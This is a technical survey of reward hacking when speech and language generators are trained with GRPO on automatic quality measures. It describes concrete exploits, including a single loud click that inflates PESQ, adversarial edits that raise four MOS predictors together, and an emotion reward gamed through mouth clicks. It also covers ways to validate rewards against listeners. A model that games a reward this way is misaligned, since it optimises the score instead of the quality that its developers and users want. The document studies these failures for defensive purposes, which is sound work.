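According to Gehrmann, researchers first responded to these failures by adding imitation or extra hand-written terms to the reward. They then moved to measures that compare meaning instead of words, which reduced reward hacking considerably. But tests of newer reward models still usually measure how often the reward picks the better output, and not whether the sizes of its scores are meaningful, even though GRPO uses those sizes. Gehrmann also cites evidence that a reward's weakest results predict the trained model's performance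 better than its average results do, as one would expect if training pushes the model toward large errors in the reward.

Meanwhile, word overlap has made an unexpected return. Chang and colleagues used BLEU to compare pairs of chatbot answers with references written by other language models. With five references per question, it agreed with people 74.2% of the time, close to the 76.7% and 77.6% of two strong learned reward models. They then trained three language models with GRPO, using BLEU as the only reward, and compared them with models trained in other ways. These are average scores on four tests of following instructions:

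| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

Human judges rated the answers of BLEU-trained models about as highly as those of models trained with the learned reward. This is a success for a hand-designed reward, and it shows that training on BLEU does not always harm a model.

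It doesn't justify the original argument, however, because much depends on the references and the amount of training. When a very small language model wrote the reference, BLEU's agreement with people fell to 60.9%, below that of the rule that picks the longer answer. Agreement was also poor for mathematics, where correct answers can look quite different. Training was only a single pass over 5,000 prompts, and the starting models had plenty to learn from better answers. The 74.2% figure also comes from pairs of answers from two different chatbots. GRPO requires telling apart several answers from one chatbot, which is probably harder.

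Open-ended outputs can also be scored with checklists. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) lists explicit criteria for a good answer and has a language model judge the answer against them. This raised scores on multiple-choice science questions and on a medical test, though the medical result is partly circular because that test also uses checklists. The criteria matched human preferences better when the model that wrote them could see a reference answer.

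*RubricRL* (2025), which applies checklists to image generation, checked both the reward and the resulting images against human judgments. The model that checked the criteria agreed with people in 94.8% of cases. This shows that it applies the checklist correctly, but not that the checklist covers everything people care about. In a more useful test, people saw images from models trained with different rewards and picked the best one. Across 100 prompts, they chose the checklist-trained model's images most often.

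### When a weak measure still helps

One could reply that all this asks too much of a reward. Developers don't need a perfect measure, only one that points in roughly the right direction for as long as they use it. The reply is right as far as it goes. If errors are normal, the expected quality of the best of 100 outputs is

2.51 × (correlation between score and quality)

Even ROUGE-1's correlation of 0.29 would then give a gain of 0.73 standard deviations. A more accurate measure would give a larger gain, but any positive correlation helps.

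Several experiments support the reply. Shu and colleagues also trained translation models on a version of BLEU, which raised their BLEU scores by less than one point. Judges found these translations more accurate than the original models' translations in 26% of cases and less accurate in 16%, a better result than training on BLEURT produced. Chen and Bansal trained a sentence selector on ROUGE, and judges preferred its summaries to those of an earlier system for both relevance and readability. Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, got a similar result by adding rewards for key phrases and logical consistency to ROUGE. Judges in the two summary studies did not compare each model with its version from before reinforcement learning, so other parts of the design may explain some of their preference.

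In these cases, the models had limited opportunity to exploit the measure. BLEU rose only slightly in the translation study. Chen and Bansal's reward could change which sentences the system selected but not how it rewrote them, so it couldn't train the rewriter to produce fragments like those Paulus and colleagues found. A KL penalty or a mixed objective can similarly keep a model near outputs on which the measure still works.

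The reply holds when the measure ranks the model's current outputs better than chance, the model can't reach outputs that the measure greatly overrates, and training stops before either condition fails. Learned rewards have the same limits. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training on an early version of their reward model improved summaries. With heavier training, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more, but they liked them less. Eventually, the reward model tended to favour the summaries that people liked less.

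Agreement measured before training can support only the first of these conditions. In the best-of-N example, two measures have similar correlations, 0.71 and 0.67, but quality keeps rising with one and collapses with the other somewhere between 100 and 1,000 outputs. To find where quality collapses, a developer needs human ratings of what the model produces during training.

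## When the score rises and the sound does not improve

In reward hacking, the measure stops tracking the quality its designers built it to measure. A predicted quality score rises, but people judging quality hear no improvement, or hear something worse. The call-centre voice had a different problem. Listeners found it flat because its reward had never covered prosody.

Formal definitions of reward hacking use different criteria. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a reward unhackable if raising it can never lower performance on the true goal, and show that almost no useful reward qualifies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more practical definition. They count a case as reward hacking if the reward correlates positively with the true goal on the outputs of a base policy, such as a model after supervised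 fine-tuning, but training on that reward makes the policy worse on the true goal than the base policy was. The first condition excludes rewards that never tracked the goal, and the second excludes training that helps less than hoped.

By this definition, the flattened voice probably counts as reward hacking too, because the true goal includes everything listeners want. The narrower meaning is more useful for deciding what to repair. If the measure overrates some sounds, it needs to be fixed or replaced. If the optimiser searches too hard, or works from a faulty copy of the measure, the training has to change. If the evaluation uses the same measure as the training, nobody will notice either fault.

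### The PESQetarian

A good example comes from speech enhancement. Researchers in that field often judge their systems by PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a 2001 standard for telephone networks that its publisher has since withdrawn. The PESQ program matches the loudness and timing of the processed recording and the clean original, converts both into a representation modelled on human hearing, adds up the differences, and turns the total into a predicted mean opinion score (MOS).

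In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on different goals. One version minimised the squared difference between its output and the clean recording. Another, which they named the PESQetarian, maximised only PESQ. The table includes POLQA, the standard that replaced PESQ. POLQA could score only a little over half of the test recordings, mainly because many were too short.

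| | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

On this test set, a PESQ of 3.82 would have implied a state-of-the-art system. Ten audio experts then rated ten recordings in each version from 0 to 100. They scored the PESQetarian's output lower than the noisy recordings it was supposed to clean, probably because the output contained high-pitched artefacts. The version trained on squared error scored highest of the trained models.

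The first fault is in the measure, since PESQ gave a high score to speech that experts disliked and that its successor rated very low. Optimisation made this worse because nothing constrained the network to produce ordinary speech. The evaluation worked only because the team did not rely on PESQ alone. Word error rate (WER) would have helped little, because it was almost the same for the network's output as for the noisy input.

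### How one click raises the score

To expose more of PESQ's weaknesses, De Oliveira and colleagues trained a related model to raise PESQ while distorting the waveform as much as possible. This model learned to begin each recording with a click so loud that the speech after it became inaudible. They then tested the click alone by changing only the first sample of each noisy recording, one of 16,000 in each second of audio, to 666. The average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

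The click disrupts the step that matches loudness, in which PESQ estimates loudness by squaring every sample and adding up the squares. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.1, so the squares add up to 480. One sample of 666 adds 443,556, which makes the total about 925 times too large and the estimated loudness about 30 times too high. This error makes the later steps severely underestimate how much the recording differs from the clean one. The click itself doesn't count as a difference in those steps, because they fade each short stretch of audio in from zero, which multiplies the click, the very first sample, by zero.

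The team fixed this flaw in the version of PESQ they used for training. The fixed version multiplies the 85th percentile of the squares by the number of samples instead of adding up the squares, so one extreme sample barely affects the result. Its scores still correlated with the original's at 0.973, and the click no longer inflated them.

Other flaws remained because the PESQetarian could score highly without the click. In another test, the team directly adjusted six noisy recordings to raise their PESQ, locking the first and last few hundred samples so that no click could appear there. PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, but POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The adjusted recordings were distorted, and their noise was louder than before.

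Part of the problem is how PESQ is usually run. Its guidelines specify at least 3.2 seconds of speech and recommend half a second of silence at each end, but common software scores recordings that meet neither condition.

### From a training loss to a reward

The PESQetarian learned from a differentiable loss, not by reinforcement learning. The loss used a slightly simplified version of PESQ that gradients can pass through, so the optimiser could calculate how to change each sample of the output to raise the score. GRPO receives only the final score of each output and has to find improvements by trial and error.

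Some of the damage occurs only with the differentiable method, because it optimises a simplified copy of PESQ. When the team adjusted the six recordings, the simplified score rose to 4.40 but the real score reached only 3.76. For some recordings, the real score eventually fell while the simplified one kept improving. GRPO avoids this problem by running the real PESQ program.

The weaknesses of the real program do carry over. PESQ overrates a recording with the click, whatever produced it. If a policy trained with GRPO produced the click, that reading would get the highest advantage in its group, and the click would become more likely. But the policy would first have to produce it by chance, which a good speech model with a KL penalty might never do. The team notes that even with gradients, which weaknesses a network exploits depends on the weights in the loss and on the network's random starting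 point.

Real products may never be trained on PESQ alone, so the same research group tested models that use it as a small extra term. In *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?*, De Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2026) compared published enhancers with and without this term, and had twelve audio experts choose between pairs of recordings. The experts generally preferred the versions without it.

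In one enhancer, the larger of two PESQ weights raised PESQ from 2.91 to 3.73. COVL, a popular measure of overall quality, also rose, from 3.53 to 4.33. But COVL is a weighted sum that includes PESQ, and the analysis found that PESQ dominates it, so the rise in COVL mostly reflected the rise in PESQ.

The other enhancer learned from a network that imitates PESQ. On recordings unlike its training data, the version with the PESQ term scored slightly lower even on PESQ than the version without it, at 2.16 against 2.21. This is probably because the network imitated PESQ poorly outside the data it had learned from, so the fault here was in the optimisation.

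### Four predictors raised together

Newer predictors trained on listeners' ratings can be fooled, as the older PESQ formula can. In *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) pushed one such predictor, DNSMOS, to scores of their choosing by adding sounds no louder than about 3% of the speech's peak. When 35 people were asked which pairs of recordings differed, they did no better than guessing.

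Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, asked whether several predictors together would be a better guide. If four networks with different designs and training data all rate a recording higher, perhaps it really does sound better. They took the output of seven enhancement systems from a 2026 competition called URGENT, six finalists and the organisers' baseline, and left the systems themselves alone. To each recording they added a signal, which they adjusted over 500 steps to minimise

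(1 − λ) × distance from the original recording − λ × average of the four predicted scores

A larger λ gives more weight to the scores and less to staying close to the original. The table gives the range of changes across the seven systems, each averaged over 1,023 recordings. Distill-MOS is a fifth predictor that the adjustment did not use.

| Predictor | Change, λ = 0.005 | Change, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
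| DNSMOS | +0.24 to +0.52 | +0.50 to +0.75 |
| NISQA | +1.04 to +1.31 | +1.67 to +2.06 |
| UTMOS | +0.13 to +0.21 | +0.47 to +0.69 |
| SCOREQ | +0.12 to +0.20 | +0.28 to +0.46 |
| Distill-MOS (not used) | −0.01 to +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.02 |

All four scores rose for every system. With the larger λ, the baseline's average over the four predictors went up by 0.91 points, twice the original gap between the baseline and the top-ranked system. Measures that compare a recording with the clean speech or its transcript mostly stayed the same or got slightly worse.

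Listeners heard no improvement. Twelve people who work on speech processing took a MUSHRA test with ten recordings from each of two finalists. The researchers excluded one listener for marking down the hidden clean recording. The remaining 11 rated the adjusted versions 0.22, 1.20 and 0.65 points lower than the originals on a 100-point scale.

None of these differences was statistically significant, but a poorly run test with only a few listeners would also find no significant difference. Ochiai and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which estimates how large the true difference could be, given the ratings. The 0.65-point drop, for example, has a 90% interval from about −2.2 to +0.9. The end farther from zero gives the equivalence bound, so at the usual 5% level, the true difference is smaller than 2.2 points in either direction. The bounds for the other two comparisons are 1.8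 and 4.3 points.

The same listeners rated the two finalists' original recordings 8.48 points apart. Even the loosest bound, 4.3 points, is about half that gap, so the test could detect the sort of difference that separates real systems, and the adjustment made no such difference. The interval behind that bound runs from −4.3 to +1.9, so most of it represents harm, and the largest improvement it allows is less than two points. The 8.48-point gap is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 14.5, and ten recordings cannot represent every kind of noise. Still, any real benefit must have been very small for a rise of this size in four predictors.

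The adjustment would still have changed which systems reached the competition's listening test. The leaderboard ranked 24 entries by the four predictors and eight other measures, and the top six went on to the test. Adjusting only the baseline's recordings moved it from 13th place to 6th, so it would have taken another team's place in the test while sounding no better than before. The measures and the evaluation were both at fault, because the predictors responded to changes that listeners did not value and the ranking relied on those predictors.

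### What agreement between measures is worth

Part of this experiment supports the case for combining measures. When Ochiai and colleagues adjusted the baseline's recordings to raise DNSMOS alone, using the larger λ, DNSMOS rose by 0.88, but the other three predictors' scores fell and the baseline dropped from 13th place to 15th.

The four measures stopped disagreeing once the search optimised for all of them. An optimiser working on their sum can exploit any weakness they share, or combine separate tricks for each measure if those tricks fit into the same recording. Agreement between the measures is good evidence about recordings that nobody has adjusted to score well on them, but after training on their sum, successful optimisation would produce the same agreement whether or not the sound had improved.

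This affects how to read the usual evidence for composite rewards. In FlowSE-GRPO, the DNSMOS score rose from 3.37 before reinforcement learning to 3.59, which Wang and colleagues thought implausible. The model trained on their combined reward still scored 3.55, so about four fifths of that rise remained.

Berdoz and colleagues studied two enhancers, UniSE and GenSE, but their listeners heard only UniSE. The evidence for GenSE consists of DNSMOS scores and scores from a personalised version of DNSMOS, which rose from 2.96 to 4.36 on speakerphone recordings. The paper presents the rise in the personalised score as a sign that the training generalises to measures outside the reward, but this is a weak test because a variant of DNSMOS may well share the original's weaknesses.

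Distill-MOS was more informative because it wasn't used in the adjustment. Its score barely changed, and neither did the listeners' ratings. But success in one experiment doesn't make it a substitute for listeners, and it would no longer be a useful check if a developer added it to the reward.

### Direct edits and trained generators

One objection is that it is much easier to get a false score by editing a recording directly than by training a generator. Ochiai and colleagues' method could change each sample separately, at up to 48,000 samples per second, and it used gradients to compute a new signal for each recording. TTS-1 generates 50 tokens per second, which a decoder trained on real audio turns into sound. GRPO gives it no gradients from the predictors, and whatever it learns has to work across many different sentences. Such a model may be unable to produce a faint signal designed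 for one recording.

*Technical Report for MERL's Real-TSE Challenge Submission* (Klement, Masuyama and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks out one speaker from a noisy conversation. Adding small terms for DNSMOS and speaker similarity to the system's training barely changed its DNSMOS score, which was 2.84 with the terms and 2.89 without them. Similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the team could hear no clear difference in the few examples they compared. Editing the finished recordings directly raised DNSMOS from 2.83 to 4.18. The team describes this direct edit as an upper bound on what training could achieve, and their own training fell far short of it. They also suspect that some rival teams accidentally inflated their scores through training, because several DNSMOS scores on the leaderboard were above 3.5, while clean studio speech gets about 3.2. No one has tested this.

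In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) tried both routes on a predictor they had trained themselves. Direct edits guided by gradients fooled it on nearly 100% of recordings. A small policy trained with GRPO, which could only shift a codec's internal representation of the speech, fooled it on about 23%. They caution that the two rates are not strictly comparable, and the second varied widely between training runs.

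But a decoder doesn't remove the weakness. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) made changes that had to pass through a codec or a vocoder (a network that turns a spectrogram into sound), both common parts of speech generators. Starting from 30 clean recordings, they could degrade the speech badly while UTMOS stayed close to its original score. They used gradients and held the score steady instead of raising it, but the result shows that speech can sound bad and keep a high score even after passing through a generator's usual components.

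Training itself has also produced high scores that did not reflect better sound. *Improving Speech Enhancement with Multi-Metric Supervision from Learned Quality Assessment* (2025) reports that enhancers trained on real-world recordings learned to exploit a quality predictor, scoring high without sounding better. Alavi and Williamson saw signs of the same thing with GRPO. Their enhancer's reward rose by 0.26 points while its PESQ fell by 0.23 and the ratio of speech to distortion dropped by 6 decibels. NISQA rose too, although it was not in the reward, so checking the result with a separate predictor could have given false reassurance. The training had no KL penalty. The study had no listeners, so we don't know how bad the result sounded. Listeners rated Berdoz and colleagues' enhancer trained on DNSMOS alone below the model with no reinforcement learning.

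The closest text-to-speech case is *RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to express emotions using an emotion-recognition network as the reward. The model began producing mouth clicks and harsh consonants such as "p" and "t", which the network scored as emotion. Twenty listeners rated its naturalness at 3.61, compared with 3.72 for the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. After the team retrained the reward network to be harder to exploit, naturalness reached 3.81.

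This shows that a generator limited to choosing tokens can find its own ways to raise the score without improving the sound. The setup differs from GRPO on a hand-designed reward, though, because the training passed gradients through the reward network. The margins of error on 3.61 and 3.72 also overlap. Listeners rated the first voice as more emotional than the fine-tuned one, 3.65 against 3.52, so the reward still tracked emotion to some extent. Part of the problem was that the reward did not include naturalness.

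The reply is therefore right that Ochiai and colleagues' experiment doesn't predict how often training will go wrong. A short training run with a KL penalty may never reach a serious weakness in a speech model's reward. But the difficulty of making faint edits is not much reassurance. The direct edits left the recordings sounding about the same, whereas the trained models that reached falsely high scores often did so with audible sounds, such as high-pitched tones, clicks and harsh consonants. A generator that can't hide a signal in the audio may be able to inflate its score only through audible changes.

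## How to check a reward against human judgements

Before training, a developer can compare a reward's scores with existing human ratings and use another program to search for sounds that raise the score without sounding better. After training, listeners can judge the new voice directly. The early checks take few resources and can catch a bad reward before the developer wastes a training run on it, but only the listening test covers the voice that training with the reward produces.

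### Ranking systems and ranking clips

Researchers usually validate a speech measure by its correlation with listeners' ratings. According to Cooper's *Progress and Challenges in DNN-based Objective Quality Assessment of Synthesized Speech*, they typically report this correlation at two levels. An utterance-level correlation compares the score and rating of each clip. A system-level correlation first averages the scores and ratings across each system's clips, then compares the averages. Many studies use the Spearman correlation, which depends only on rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

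A measure can do very well at one level and terribly at the other. Suppose three systems each read the same sentence three times:

| System | Listeners' ratings | Measure's scores | Average rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.8, 2.5, 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 3.8, 3.5, 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Z | 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 | 4.8, 4.5, 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation over all nine clips is 0.73, which would look good in a paper. Yet within each system, the measure ranks the readings in the opposite order to the listeners. GRPO takes every reading in a group from one model, so only the order within a row matters. If a developer trained system Z on this measure, the three readings would get advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and training would most strongly reinforce the reading that listeners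 liked least.

Reward measures often agree less with people within a single system than across systems. *Ready to Speak* (2026) trains language models to write text that is easy to read aloud, and scores the text with an automatic formula that takes little compute. Across four systems and 20 prompts, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 with listeners' MUSHRA ratings. Within single systems, the correlation was 0.74 for two, 0.54 for a third, and 0.13 for the fourth, which consisted of texts written by people. Nearly all of those texts were close to the top of both scales.

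GRPO compares outputs for the same prompt, so even a within-system correlation, which is computed across different prompts, isn't quite the right check. Some sentences are harder to read than others, and a measure can correlate well with human judgements by detecting that difficulty. A more relevant test would be to generate several readings of each sentence with the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), have people rank them, and compute the correlation separately for each sentence.

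Common automatic measures of speech quality agree only partly with human ratings of current text-to-speech systems. In *Iterate to Differentiate*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 recent models imitate Chinese speakers, and five or six trained annotators rated each clip. Across systems, speaker similarity correlated at 0.68 with ratings of the voice match, and character accuracy at 0.51 with ratings of the content. The predictors UTMOSv2 and DNSMOS correlated at only 0.12 and 0.09 with ratings of naturalness. With 11 systems, a correlation has to exceed about 0.62 to be distinguishable from chance, and only speaker similarity clearly did. Across individual clips, speaker similarity and character accuracy agreed only weakly with the annotators' ratings, and the two predictors hardly at all.

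Shen and colleagues attribute this to the systems' scores being so close together, since the 11 systems' DNSMOS averages had a standard deviation of just 0.07. To separate them, they feed each model's output back to it as the voice to imitate, ten times, so that small faults accumulate. Averaging UTMOSv2 over the ten rounds raised its correlation to 0.46. This may help someone choose between finished systems, but a reward function has to score the first reading.

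Single clips are harder for other reasons too. *Speech Quality Assessment Model Based on Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes a predictor that ranked systems well but did worse than rival entries on single clips. The paper attributes this to fine details, such as the clarity of individual sounds, and to the biases of individual listeners.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

Another way to test a measure is to count how often it gives the higher score to the clip that people preferred. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time. *SpeechJudge* collected human judgements on 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips and tested existing measures and audio language models on part of them. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people less than 70% of the time.

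Whether 70% agreement with human judgements is poor depends on how much people agree with each other. If one vote in five goes against the majority, a measure that always matches the majority will score only 80% against individual votes. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for dialogue between several speakers, compares its automated judge with both individual annotators and the majority label, giving half credit when only one of the two judgements is a tie. Across six qualities, agreement was 65% to 73% with individual annotators and 66% to 82% with the majority label. A single accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which labels it used.

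Pair accuracy can also reveal errors that a correlation hides. Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences*, tested whether six predictors of listeners' ratings gave the same verdict as the actual ratings when comparing two speech enhancers. The verdict was either that one system was better or that the two were comparable, meaning their averages differed by no more than 0.125 points. On 23 systems, which make 253 pairs, the best predictor matched the listeners' verdict 77% of the time and DNSMOS 53%. On five systems that had processed real conversations, accuracy ranged from 9% for UTMOS to 66% for SCOREQ.

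Two of the predictors had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 on those five systems, yet gave the right verdict on only 62% and 66% of pairs. With five systems, a correlation of 0.90 means that a predictor swapped just one neighbouring pair in the ranking. So most of the wrong verdicts were probably differences that listeners didn't hear, or ties where listeners did hear a difference, rather than reversals. A researcher comparing systems might tolerate a false difference, but it matters more in GRPO, which can turn a tiny gap into a full advantage.

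Developers can also build pairs of examples to test a particular suspicion about a reward. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested five automated speech judges on pairs in which one clip was louder, had extra silence or had richer content. For comparison, fifteen listeners gave 449 judgements of which clip had better naturalness and speech quality. The judges consistently preferred richer content, while the listeners were split almost evenly. Each such test covers only one possible shortcut, but it needs no training run. Bamgbose and colleagues' deliberate mistakes instead reveal faults that people hear and predictors miss.

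### Systems outside the measure's training data

As training changes a policy, its outputs become those of a system that nobody had rated when the measure was built. The nearest test available beforehand is to try the measure on other people's systems and on unfamiliar kinds of speech. *TTSDS2* did this with 20 voice-cloning systems released between 2022 and 2024 and 200 listeners. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the systems' average ratings for naturalness:

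| Measure | Clean audiobooks | Noisy audiobooks | YouTube | Children's speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | 0.51 | 0.47 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| NISQA | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.32 | −0.29 |
| DNSMOS | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Speaker similarity (X-vector) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| WER, sign reversed | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| TTSDS2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

With 20 systems, any correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could be due to chance. UTMOS ranked the systems moderately well on audiobooks, the traditional material of speech synthesis, but no better than chance on the rest. Checking it only on clean recordings would not have revealed this problem.

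Speaker similarity has the highest correlation in the table, 0.82, although listeners rated naturalness and not how well the voices matched. Systems that copy a voice well probably also tend to sound natural, since better models are better at most things. Readings from a single model may show no such link, so the correlation is not evidence that rewarding similarity would make a voice more natural. System-level correlations can always mislead in this way, however many systems a study includes.

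The benchmark's own score was the most consistent, but it can't be used directly as a GRPO reward because it needs a set of 50 to 100 clips, whose distribution of features such as pitch it compares with that of real speech. The score weights its four parts equally. When the team instead fitted the weights to listeners' ratings on three kinds of speech and tested them on the fourth, equal weights did better in three of the four tests, and some fitted weights were negative. Fitting a reward's weights by regression on a small listening study is likely to lead to similar problems.

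Extra training on rated clips from the right domain improves a predictor, but mainly on systems included in that training. Kusunoki and colleagues adapted predictors with 300 clips from recordings of conversations. When the clips included the systems and speakers under test, the accuracy of a predictor called Distill-MOS rose from 49% to 99%. When they came from other systems and speakers, it fell to 44%. The difference was much smaller for SCOREQ, which reached 98% and 86%. Validating a predictor on the systems that supplied its training data can therefore greatly overstate its accuracy on other systems.

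Validation also goes out of date. Cooper cites a 2015 result that error rates from commercial speech recognisers correlated at 0.94 with those from human transcribers. In 2026, Borodin and colleagues described the agreement between recognisers' error rates and listeners as only loose. The studies differ in other ways too, but a recogniser can easily rank systems when some of them produce speech that is hard to understand, and few systems do so today.

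A measure that matches human judgements on unfamiliar systems is more likely to keep working as the policy changes. This test is limited, though, because those systems were not trained to score highly on the measure.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Besides checking single measures, a developer needs to know whether the complete reward, with its formulas and weights, ranks outputs as people would. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that requires neither a training run nor a known correct reward. A person ranks a set of trajectories, each the whole course of one attempt at a task, and the reward function ranks the same trajectories by their total reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well the two rankings agree.

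TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The formula is called Kendall's tau-b, and it gives 1 for full agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

One example is a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The behaviours to rank include a way of driving that is safe 90% of the time and ends in a crash 10% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

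| Behaviour | Expected reward | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The person and the reward agree on five and disagree on the sixth, because most people would rather leave the car parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash. There are no ties, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

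A designer can then use the coefficient to repair the reward function. With a crash penalty of 90, the gamble's expected reward is 0, which ties it with parking, and TAC rises to 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. With a penalty of 100, the gamble's expected reward falls to −1 and TAC reaches 1. Multiplying every reward by ten correctly leaves TAC unchanged, because the ranking of behaviours stays the same.

A trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC) of 1 means that the reward ranks the listed behaviours as the human does, but it doesn't show that they agree on other behaviours. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking behaviours that differ in kind, such as those of partly trained agents that learned from different rewards. In their test task, the TAC from 12 well-chosen trajectories closely tracked the TAC from 1,200.

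### Two studies with practitioners

Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners took part in a test of whether the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) helps people choose a reward. The test used a small grid world where an agent has to find food and water, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. In each round, the practitioners saw two reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and picked the reward they thought fitted the ranking better. Everyone worked under three conditions: the rewards alone, the rewards with their TAC, and the rewards with TAC and a chart of the rankings.

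Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also had TAC, and 95% when they had both TAC and the chart. The paper reports a 41% relative improvement in success over seeing the rewards alone. It also reports that 82% of participants preferred having the coefficient, meaning they found the information in one of the two TAC conditions the most useful.

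The gain is large for such a small group, but the test favoured TAC. The researchers, rather than a human expert, ranked the trajectories by how long the agent avoided hunger, and they used the same quantity afterwards to decide which reward had trained the better agents. TAC would be less helpful if the rankings came from an expert who made mistakes or cared about something slightly different.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with a real person's preferences. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags, and marked the better landing in each pair. Eleven other practitioners then tuned eight reward weights by hand. All of them watched 15 of these pairs and saw the total reward their current weights gave each clip.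 Six also saw the TAC, updated after every change.

The researchers then trained agents on each final reward. Agents from the TAC group landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the control group, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). The control group's average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, which would result if one of its five members wrote a reward that always worked and the other four wrote rewards that never did. If a second control participant had happened to write a reward that worked, much of the apparent benefit could have disappeared. Participants with TAC also reported a 30% lower mental workload, though they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the control group.

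### Using the coefficient for speech

Both studies used control problems, where a program can determine which reward was better by counting landings or hungry steps. For speech, only listeners can judge which reward produces the better voice. The ranking also comes from one expert and has to be consistent, so if behaviour A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Listeners disagree, and their majority votes can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. A speech developer would have to average several people's judgements, and might reasonably leave out pairs on which they split evenly.

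The items to rank would also change. For GRPO, they should be readings of the same sentence in the same voice, with a separate coefficient for each sentence. Eight readings make 28 pairs, so 50 sentences would give 1,400 comparisons. That is a sizeable listening study, but its results could be reused for every later version of the reward. To follow the advice about variety, the developer could include readings from models already trained on other rewards, such as a flat reading and one with clicks. If all the readings come from the SFT model, the test gives little evidence about the kinds of readings that training might produce.

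TAC also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10 have the same coefficient as rewards of 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, although GRPO would turn them into different advantages. The first set would train the model almost entirely to avoid the worst reading. That may match what the developer wants, but a perfect coefficient isn't evidence that it does.

### Five attackers for each predictor

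A measure can pass all these checks and still give too high a score to sounds that no one has produced yet. Alavi and Williamson searched for such sounds systematically, in what seems to be the first comparison of common predictors under the same attack. They applied their GRPO-trained codec attack to 500 speech clips, keeping the size of the change fixed, and tested three widely used predictors alongside SSL-MOS, which they had trained themselves.

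An attack counted as a success if it met two conditions. The predicted score had to rise by more than 0.3 points, and at least one of four other measures had to get worse by a set margin. These were an estimate of intelligibility, the ratio of speech to distortion, a comparison with the original in a speech network's representation, and a recogniser's error rate. The results differ enormously between predictors:

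| Predictor | Clips exploited, average of five attackers | Clips exploited, best attacker | Average rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISQA | 90% | 92% | 0.95 |
| SSL-MOS | 21% | 25% | 0.19 |
| DNSMOS | 14% | 20% | 0.12 |
| UTMOS | 6% | 8% | 0.14 |

Five attackers were trained for each predictor because the result from a single attacker can be misleading. Against one repaired version of SSL-MOS, attackers that differed only in their random starting point succeeded on between 0% and 38% of the clips. A developer who had trained only the attacker that never succeeded would have declared the predictor safe.

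Passing a clip through the codec changes its predicted score even without an attack, by an average of −0.10 to +0.14 points depending on the predictor. Alavi and Williamson therefore used an unattacked codec copy of each clip as the baseline instead of the original recording. Using the original would have changed the rate for DNSMOS from 14% to 18% and the rate for NISQA from 90% to 84%. For one repaired predictor, the rate was 31% with one baseline and 8% with the other.

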